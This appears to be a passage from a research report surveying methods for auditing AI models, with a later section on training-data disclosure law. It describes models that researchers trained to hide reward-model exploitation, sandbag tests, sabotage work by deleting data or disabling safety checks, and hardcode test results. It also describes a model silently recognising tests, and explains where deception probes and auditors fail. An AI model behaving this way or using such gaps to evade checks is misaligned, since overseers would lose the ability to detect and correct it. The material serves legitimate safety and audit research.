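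A simpler method did just as well on the hidden goals. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method's median AUROC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for their most complex probe. A company could let an auditor run this test with grey-box access, without revealing the weights.

The setting in which an auditor tests a model can matter more than which detector the auditor uses. One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to customers whom the system prompt marked as enterprise users. When the model lied to enterprise users by denying this, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but it flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to free users.

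A high AUROC can also hide poor performance at the threshold an auditor would use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. If an auditor screened 10,000 reports, 100 of them false, a probe with that performance at a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 19 of the false reports and wrongly flag about 99 honest ones.

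*AgentDecept* also uses a method that outsiders can apply without the developer's help. The researchers ran text written by Google's Gemini through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the open model's activations. This shows how GLM represents the text, not what Gemini computed when writing it.

Probes depend on their designers' choices just as circuits do. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of training prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and they recommend a separate probe for each kind of deception. Because results depend so heavily on the prompts, a developer could train several probes and report only the one that finds the least deception. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the training data and threshold in advance. Both the UK institute and Hollinsworth's team have released data and probes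 that would help.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have done less well in practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried using them to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did better and took little compute to run, and the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, presented at the ICML conference the same year, reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. The simpler methods could also expose the misleading patterns and poor-quality data that sparse autoencoders revealed.

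One participant in the online discussion *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* replied that these results matter little to someone who only wants to discover unknown concepts. This is a good defence, because a regulator often does not know what to look for, and a probe cannot be trained until somebody does. The participant also thought it unfair to compare the methods at a single layer, since a concept may be easier to pick out at another, but had hoped for wider uses and took the results as bad news.

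Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the concepts discovered by autoencoders are real. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions so they could check the answers. In the more realistic version, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance, which would normally count as a success. But three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequent ones, while the fourth recovered 43%.

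Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they had set some parts to random values and then fixed or restricted those parts.

| Standard test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well people or models can interpret the directions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
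| Making targeted changes to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results mean that a developer's good scores on these tests are weak evidence that its list of labelled concepts is correct. They don't prove that sparse autoencoders find nothing real, because the partly random versions still learned a good deal when training adjusted their other parts. The experiment used open models and took about 12 hours on one graphics processor per autoencoder, so a university or a well-equipped regulator could repeat it.

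*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues against abandoning the idea. It finds that linear probes also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations, and proposes better ways to calculate which directions are active.

### Explanations in ordinary language

Anthropic has continued to develop methods for reading the internals of its largest models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the company concedes that the results of its earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". Its newer method describes a model's internal activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Training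 rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, but does not directly reward them for being true. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variance.

The descriptions have still led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the answer began, which made the researchers suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language. This is strong evidence because the training data confirmed the explanation independently.

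The method also picked up signs that Claude recognised a safety or ability test without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned that it might be in a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

However, the descriptions often contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring words were more reliable than those that did not. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they cannot check claims about Claude's unspoken beliefs in the same way.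 The model that writes the descriptions is also powerful enough to generate guesses about things the activation does not contain.

Outsiders can use the method on open models, since Anthropic released the code and several trained versions. Training a version for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on Claude, because they have neither its weights nor the training data that confirmed the language finding. In one small experiment, Claude gave even numbers when asked for odd ones because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that even this behaviour does not seem reproducible through the public version of the model.

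### Internal evidence in audit reports

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, want outside evaluators to routinely receive evidence from a model's internals. They argue that ordinary testing cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model without one. Laws that require such assurances therefore presume more access than independent evaluators have, a difference they call the audit gap. They propose extending the voluntary agreements under which developers already let outsiders test models before release, so that evaluators also receive results from probes, comparisons of the model before and after training, and activation patching. Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another to see whether the output changes.

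They accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. In arguing for probes, they cite Apollo's detection rates of 95–99%, which appeared before Cooney and colleagues published their correction. The argument for access still holds, since the UK institute could not have tested the probes without internal access. But the lower figures make it harder to treat a probe's failure to detect deception as proof that a model is honest.

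Auditors who are given internal evidence may not use it well. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026), a small language model wrote audit reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, using different evidence packages. One contained key sentences from the passage, another contained internal evidence about how Gemma 2 2B processed it, and a hybrid contained both. A decoy contained internal evidence from a different passage. Human reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5.

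| Evidence package | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key sentences | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Hybrid | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Decoy | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Internal evidence on its own made the reports less useful and less well supported. The hybrid reports were the most useful, but the gain was small, and the hybrid package held about 23 items, compared with three for the key sentences. More worryingly, 39 of the 60 reports based on decoys were largely correct about the passage but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditing model cited 96% of the irrelevant labels from sparse autoencoders, slightly more than the 93% when the labels belonged to the right passage.

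The task gave internal evidence little chance to help, because the passage contained everything an auditor needed. Such evidence might help more in an audit of a model's hidden behaviour. The auditor was a small language model, and human experts might be better at noticing the decoys. A regulator could easily check this by giving its own auditors some irrelevant evidence and seeing whether they object.

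*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes two further obstacles. Most of these methods require direct access to a model's weights and specialist skills that few people outside the field have. Running the analysis on the developer's own servers, as Casper and colleagues proposed, would solve the access problem, but the auditor would still need enough expertise to recognise a faulty result. The mistake in Apollo's threshold was in public code, but it was found only when another team of specialists tried to reproduce the figures.

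## Blind audits of models with known hidden flaws

In a blind audit, also called an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, such as a hidden goal, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know the answer, so they can count successes and compare tools. The audit tests the entire investigation because a tool can score well on its own test and still be of little use to someone investigating a whole model.

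### A model that exploited its own grading

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe an influential early auditing game they ran at Anthropic. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The team gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, even where those scores were wrong.

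Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the team first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included favoring recipes with chocolate and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams won an auditing game by discovering what connected a model's odd behaviours. Finding one of those behaviours, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, was not enough to win.

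Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that success on this task in earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. That data included the invented documents, so an auditor who searched it for "reward model" could find the explanation written out. Automated auditors using a sparse autoencoder, a tool for reading the model's internals, succeeded when the autoencoder was trained on the same data as the model but failed when its training data left out the fictitious study. The autoencoder may have served mainly to search for incriminating documents. A regulator who obtained a model's weights but not its training data could therefore miss the cause of a flaw.

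Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the automated auditors described in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. Under realistic conditions, a single agent solved the auditing game 13% of the time, partly because it tended to stick with its first idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Agents using Anthropic's newer method, which describes a model's activations in sentences, could find the cause without any training data. But the researchers applied the method at the layer where earlier work had found the relevant information. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals.

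Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search the data from every stage. The agents with all the data assumed that the problem came from the later stages and mostly looked there.

### AuditBench

Results from one model may not hold for others, and human auditors cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with hidden flaws and an automated auditor to investigate them. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers taught Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a milder or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

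The auditor was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to plain chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
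| Writing the user's side of a conversation, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. They worked because a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them, and without it they did no better than plain chat.

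White-box tools helped only on some models. Among models given the milder training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned it from conversations. Among models given the stronger training, the tools reduced success by three to four percentage points on both kinds. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

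White-box tools made a large difference in a few cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed that concepts related to AI governance were active. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with the best black-box tools.

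A tool's score also depends on how the researchers planted the flaw. A tool that has the model continue raw text succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned about their flaw by predicting documents and received the milder training. The tool is well suited to exposing such a flaw because it makes the model write documents. It might do much worse on a flaw that arose in another way.

### Why good evidence may not help an auditor

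Several tools in AuditBench produced accurate clues that the auditor failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations.

Auditors may neglect a tool. In two thirds of the runs where the auditor could make the model continue raw text, it never did.

A tool can also distract auditors. Those that read Petri's reports questioned the model only about a third as often as those with plain chat, and many used their questions to pursue flaws Petri had suggested, such as a desire for self-preservation. Altering a model's activations to make it more honest often led it to confess to flaws it did not have, which the auditor then investigated.

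An auditor can have a relevant clue and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating.

A more capable auditor would probably use more of the clues it finds, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. The results for specific tools may therefore depend as much on Claude Haiku 4.5 as on the tools.

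Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark measures how often an auditor finds the flaw, but not how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none.

### Models that hide their abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. It studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests. Sandbagging could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. The game also included models that did not sandbag.

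One team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on at least one test and three were benign. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to examine them by reading their answers, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. In a second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the auditors thought each model was to be sandbagging.

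| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average in each phase. In the first phase, they accused all three benign models and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Their success with Oak was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its results on a reasoning test, where it was not sandbagging, and less suspicious of its results on the cybersecurity test, where it was.

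Some of the false alarms came from harmless behaviors that the first team had given the models, such as switching languages while reasoning. The auditors' probes also correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models, but the auditors did not use this evidence because the probes had raised false alarms elsewhere. The tool-to-agent gap therefore affects human specialists as well as small language models.

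Training worked better. When researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test, it regained its full ability on that test. The auditors caught Cedar this way. They ran out of time to try the method on Yew or the cybersecurity test, but later analysis suggests that they would have cleared Yew and caught Oak with it. The training sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

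Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This is useful for measuring what a model can do, since an evaluator needs only the model's best score. An outside evaluator could do this only with permission to train the model.

The game involved one team of auditors and five models, so its results do not reliably estimate how often auditors succeed. It was also a hard test, because the first team tried to deceive the auditors, as a malicious developer might.

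### Saboteurs that do not hide

Auditors did much better in a game with models that had not been trained in concealment. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or disabling safety checks. They mixed these with two benign versions. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from the models, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results.

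The human auditor classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability of sabotage above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. The automated system on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage, but that evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of transcripts into one report and average scores. The auditor found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A regulator who receives only a summary and average scores could miss the same evidence.

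The auditor, Sam Bowman, co-wrote the study and does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so the game was a fair test of Anthropic's own procedure. Outsiders would find the task harder. The saboteurs misbehaved mostly on Anthropic's internal work, and Treutlein and colleagues note that without data from that setting, these models would be difficult to tell from benign ones. The saboteurs also misbehaved on some unrelated coding tasks, which made them easier to catch.

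### Auditing medical models through queries

The models that hospitals and lenders use to predict outcomes are much simpler than chatbots, and an AI auditor can find planted flaws in them with black-box access alone. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability. They then made 24 flawed copies, each with one of three kinds of flaw:

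- The model underestimated the risk for one group of patients.
- It treated an established risk factor as protective.
- Its predictions jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

Most of the flaws were large. For example, a patient in an affected group whose predicted risk should have been 50% would get a prediction of about 27%.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It could only submit invented patients and see the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%) and listed it first in 68 of those. It missed only the smallest reversal of a risk factor. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs amount to 24 independent cases.

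It also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang had set a minimum size for a problem to count, and 60% of the 1,089 reports they could check did not meet it. Most of these described something real but small, typically a jump that would move a 50% risk to about 54%. However, 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models, almost as often as on flawed ones. Because of these false alarms, a hospital told only that the audit had found a problem would learn very little about whether its model had a serious flaw. But every report was specific enough for a program to test against the model, so a regulator could require that test before anyone acted on the report.

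A program that Liu and Yang wrote to detect the flaws found all 24. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for, and their program had a list of established risk factors that GPT-6 Astra lacked. But GPT-6 Astra's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study does not show how well GPT-6 Astra would detect an unexpected one.

GPT-6 Astra also wrote a simplified formula for each model. Its formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions, compared with 95.9% for formulas from a standard statistical method. But its typical formula had 128 terms, compared with 42 for the standard method. The more faithful formulas were much harder to read, as Suzuki and Wang's theorem would suggest.

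An accurate description of a model can still mislead people about the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% of these held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Most of the others were probably noise the models had learned.

### How planting a flaw can make it easier to find

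A planted flaw may be easier to find than a real one because of the way researchers plant it. They usually take a finished model and briefly train it further on material about a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that this training leaves obvious traces in the model's activations.

Researchers tested 33 models that had been given extra training to plant particular behaviours. They ran random web text through each model before and after this training and calculated the average difference in its activations over the first few words. They then added an amplified version of this difference to the activations while the model wrote. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke with a method for baking a cake. An AI auditor given these clues was more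 than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces that the training left in the activations.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk affects how easily tools can find it. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method, which meant any differences in detection would come mainly from the method.

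Activation oracles revealed the quirk with an average accuracy of 41.1% across the seven training methods. Accuracy was only 10.8% for the most realistic method, which worked the quirk into the model's original training data, and 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers. The ranking of the methods varied between quirks and between models from different developers, so no single correction would make the scores comparable.

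Mixing in unrelated text was less effective at hiding the quirk than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

The best results usually required a copy of the model from before the quirk was added. A regulator auditing a commercial model would need the developer to supply an earlier version, and if the flaw developed gradually, there might be no clean version to compare with. Szablewski and colleagues used models with only about a billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

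### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can also test explanation tools on odd behaviour that models already have. The true cause is unknown, but they can check whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected answers in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes.

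In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining code with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the function's range as 2 to 9 when the real range was 2 to 11. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the mistake.

The researchers then showed another AI model the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or Anthropic's natural-language descriptions of activations. None of the three tools improved its predictions. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies. All four authors had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to understate the tools' value.

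Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools do better on planted flaws because a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that has no place in the conversation, such as a secret word nobody has mentioned. An auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural mistake is usually part of the prompt, as "max" and "min" were, so its presence in the activations is no surprise. The auditor needs to know that it caused the mistake, which the tools rarely show. The sentence descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

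They also re-examined the published cases in which the sentence descriptions had helped diagnose Claude's behaviour, including its Russian replies to English prompts. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone, so these cases are weak evidence that researchers needed the tool.

The study covers only behaviour that changes when someone edits the prompt. Anyone who can query a model can investigate such behaviour directly, without an interpretability tool, for about $1 to $2 per case. The tools might be more useful for questions that editing the prompt cannot answer, such as whether a model internally represents a prompt as a likely test without showing this in its output, although those answers are also the hardest to check.

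### What planted flaws can show about real ones

If a developer's audit often misses flaws that its own staff planted, finding nothing in a new model is weak evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit catches 58% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If it catches 22%, roughly the average on the hardest AuditBench models, the chance falls only to about 8%.

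Nobody knows which of these figures would apply to a real flaw. Ordinary planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones because narrow training leaves detectable traces in the model. Flaws designed to deceive auditors, like those in the UK institute's game, may be harder to find than accidental ones. A detection rate from a blind audit therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on the rate for real flaws.

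False alarms are also hard to score, because a model without a planted flaw may still have real ones. The benign models in Anthropic's game misbehaved more than the company's commercial models, and the auditor correctly noticed this. An auditor could lose points for reporting a real problem that the organisers did not know about.

Comparisons between audits are more dependable. If two tools are tested on the same flaws and one finds more without raising more false alarms, an auditor has a reason to prefer it, at least for flaws of that kind. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several different ways. When a developer reports a clean audit, a regulator could ask it to run the same procedure on copies of the model with and without planted flaws, and to report the missed flaws and false alarms. Someone other than the auditors would have to choose the flaws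 to keep the test blind.

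## Tests of claims about training data

Access to the training data was crucial in Anthropic's early auditing game, but outsiders almost never get it for a commercial model. A developer that cannot fully explain its model's weights can still know where the training data came from, because its own staff and software collected the files. The information gap about provenance therefore comes mostly from secrecy, and much of the rest comes from poor records.

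### What depends on provenance

Authors want to know whether a developer copied their books, and other people want to know whether it used their personal details. Where the data came from also matters for bias, because a dataset may leave out some of the people a model will serve. Developers and customers care whether the data included test questions, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test should measure.

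*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the minimum information needed to answer each kind of question. Current laws require a general summary, which answers few of these questions.

| Question | What would answer it | Would a general summary do? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data include personal information? | A statement from the developer | Yes |
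| Did the developer use my name or my book? | A way to ask about particular items | No |
| Did the developer buy or license its data? | Records of licences and purchases | Only in outline |
| Do the people in the data resemble the model's users? | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
| Were these test questions in the training set? | A way to ask about particular items | No |

Knowing exactly what a model was trained on would not always settle the dispute. If courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, an author may have no claim even if she learns that a developer used her book. A developer can also compensate for an unrepresentative dataset by giving some examples more weight, and a model may be biased even if its data is representative.

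Sometimes the developer does not know the terms of use for its training data either, because companies often train on datasets that other people assembled from older ones, and the original terms get lost. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) traced the sources and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets for *The Data Provenance Initiative*. Popular hosting sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate in their licence information was above 50%. A developer that relied on those sites could break a dataset's terms without knowing it, and would repeat the sites' errors in an honest disclosure.

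### What developers must publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for this summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three sections. One identifies the provider and the model. Another lists the data sources, including public datasets, scraped websites, user data and text generated by other models. The last covers how the provider respects copyright holders' opt-outs and removes illegal content.

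This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Older models have until August 2027.

Under the template, larger companies have to list only the top 10% of the domains they scraped, measured by how much content they took from each. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that the scope of this requirement is unclear. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the campaign group Open Future, criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures.

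California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since the start of 2026, covers only generative AI. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer bought or licensed it. Shen and colleagues describe how lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary" and letting developers give a range for the number of data points.

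The law also doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The state attorney general could probably act under a general law on unfair competition and seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of its transparency rules.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. In its complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. xAI appealed, and the advocacy group CAIDP wrote in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that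 it expected a ruling later in 2026.

Developers have another reason to say little. A company that admits to training on copyrighted books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit, which could cost the company far more than the penalty for a vague summary.

### What developers have published

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all posted statements under AB 2013. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's statement the most detailed, but none was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. OpenAI lists broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google uses one statement for all its generative AI services and concedes in it that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material.

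Food labelling shows why such a concession may be of little use. When US law began to require labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. A developer can similarly protect itself by saying its data may contain anything.

EU training-data summaries were slow to appear. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four, all from smaller providers, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, later listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded. The lab found no summary for another 46 models that seemed to need one.

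| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The largest companies got much lower grades than small open projects. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they used Common Crawl, a regularly updated public copy of much of the web, but not which version, so website owners could not check whether it contained their pages. Some wording was evasive. For example, Microsoft wrote that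 it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, so readers cannot tell whether it did.

The grades come from up to 242 checks on each document and have three limitations. The lab counts optional fields as compulsory, so a C does not necessarily mean that a provider broke the law. Providers with little to disclose can also score well more easily. Bria AI, which says it trains only on licensed data, could leave much of the form empty without losing marks. Most importantly, the graders assessed what providers had written, and a detailed summary can still be false.

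### Testing for a single document

An outsider who doubts a summary of a model's training data can try membership inference, which tests whether a particular document was in the training set. Models tend to predict text from their training set slightly better than other text. A good prediction proves little by itself, because a model can also predict clichés and simple sentences it has not trained on. The strongest tests correct for this by training many reference models, some with the document and some without, and checking which group predicts the document most like the model being tested.

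Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well membership inference could identify documents in a model's training set. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.70 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data. Guessing would give 0.5. Of the 1,000 documents ranked most likely to be in one model's training set, 287 had not been in it.

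Repetition makes documents easier to detect. When the researchers trained a model on the same data ten times, the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.80. But because they had developed the model themselves, they knew how it was trained and could train others in the same way, which an outsider could not do. Their largest model had only about a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over exactly to the largest commercial models.

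Tests that need less computation once seemed to do better, with many studies reporting an AUROC of about 0.8. These studies compared documents from before a model's training cutoff with newer ones, which differ in topic and vocabulary, so a program can often separate them without using the model. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) cites research in which the tests did no better than chance when both groups of documents came from the same source.

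A low false-alarm rate matters more than the AUROC to someone making an accusation. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) tested Pythia, an open model, on six kinds of text. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its method identified between 1% and 6% of the training documents for five kinds and 55% for the sixth, computer code. The figure for code may overstate how well the method works, because a program that didn't use the model could also distinguish the training code from the other code fairly well.

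Suppose a test correctly flags 5% of the documents in a training set and wrongly flags 1% of documents outside it. A publisher tests 10,000 articles and thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer used each one.

| | In the training set | Not in the training set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 950 | 8,910 | 9,860 |

Only 50 of the 140 flagged articles were in the training set, so a positive result raises the probability from 10% to about 36%. In symbols,

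P(used | flagged) = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.36.

A negative result only slightly lowers the probability that the developer used the article, from 10% to 9.6%. To make the publisher 95% sure that the developer used a flagged article, the test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.03%.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that nobody can establish the false-alarm rate of a test for whether a commercial model was trained on a particular document. This rate is the probability that the test would have given an equally strong positive result if the developer had left the document out. Measuring it would require retraining the model without the document, which would be far too expensive even if the developer published its data and methods. Testing the model on other documents is no substitute, because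 the disputed document may be unusually easy to predict.

### Testing a whole collection

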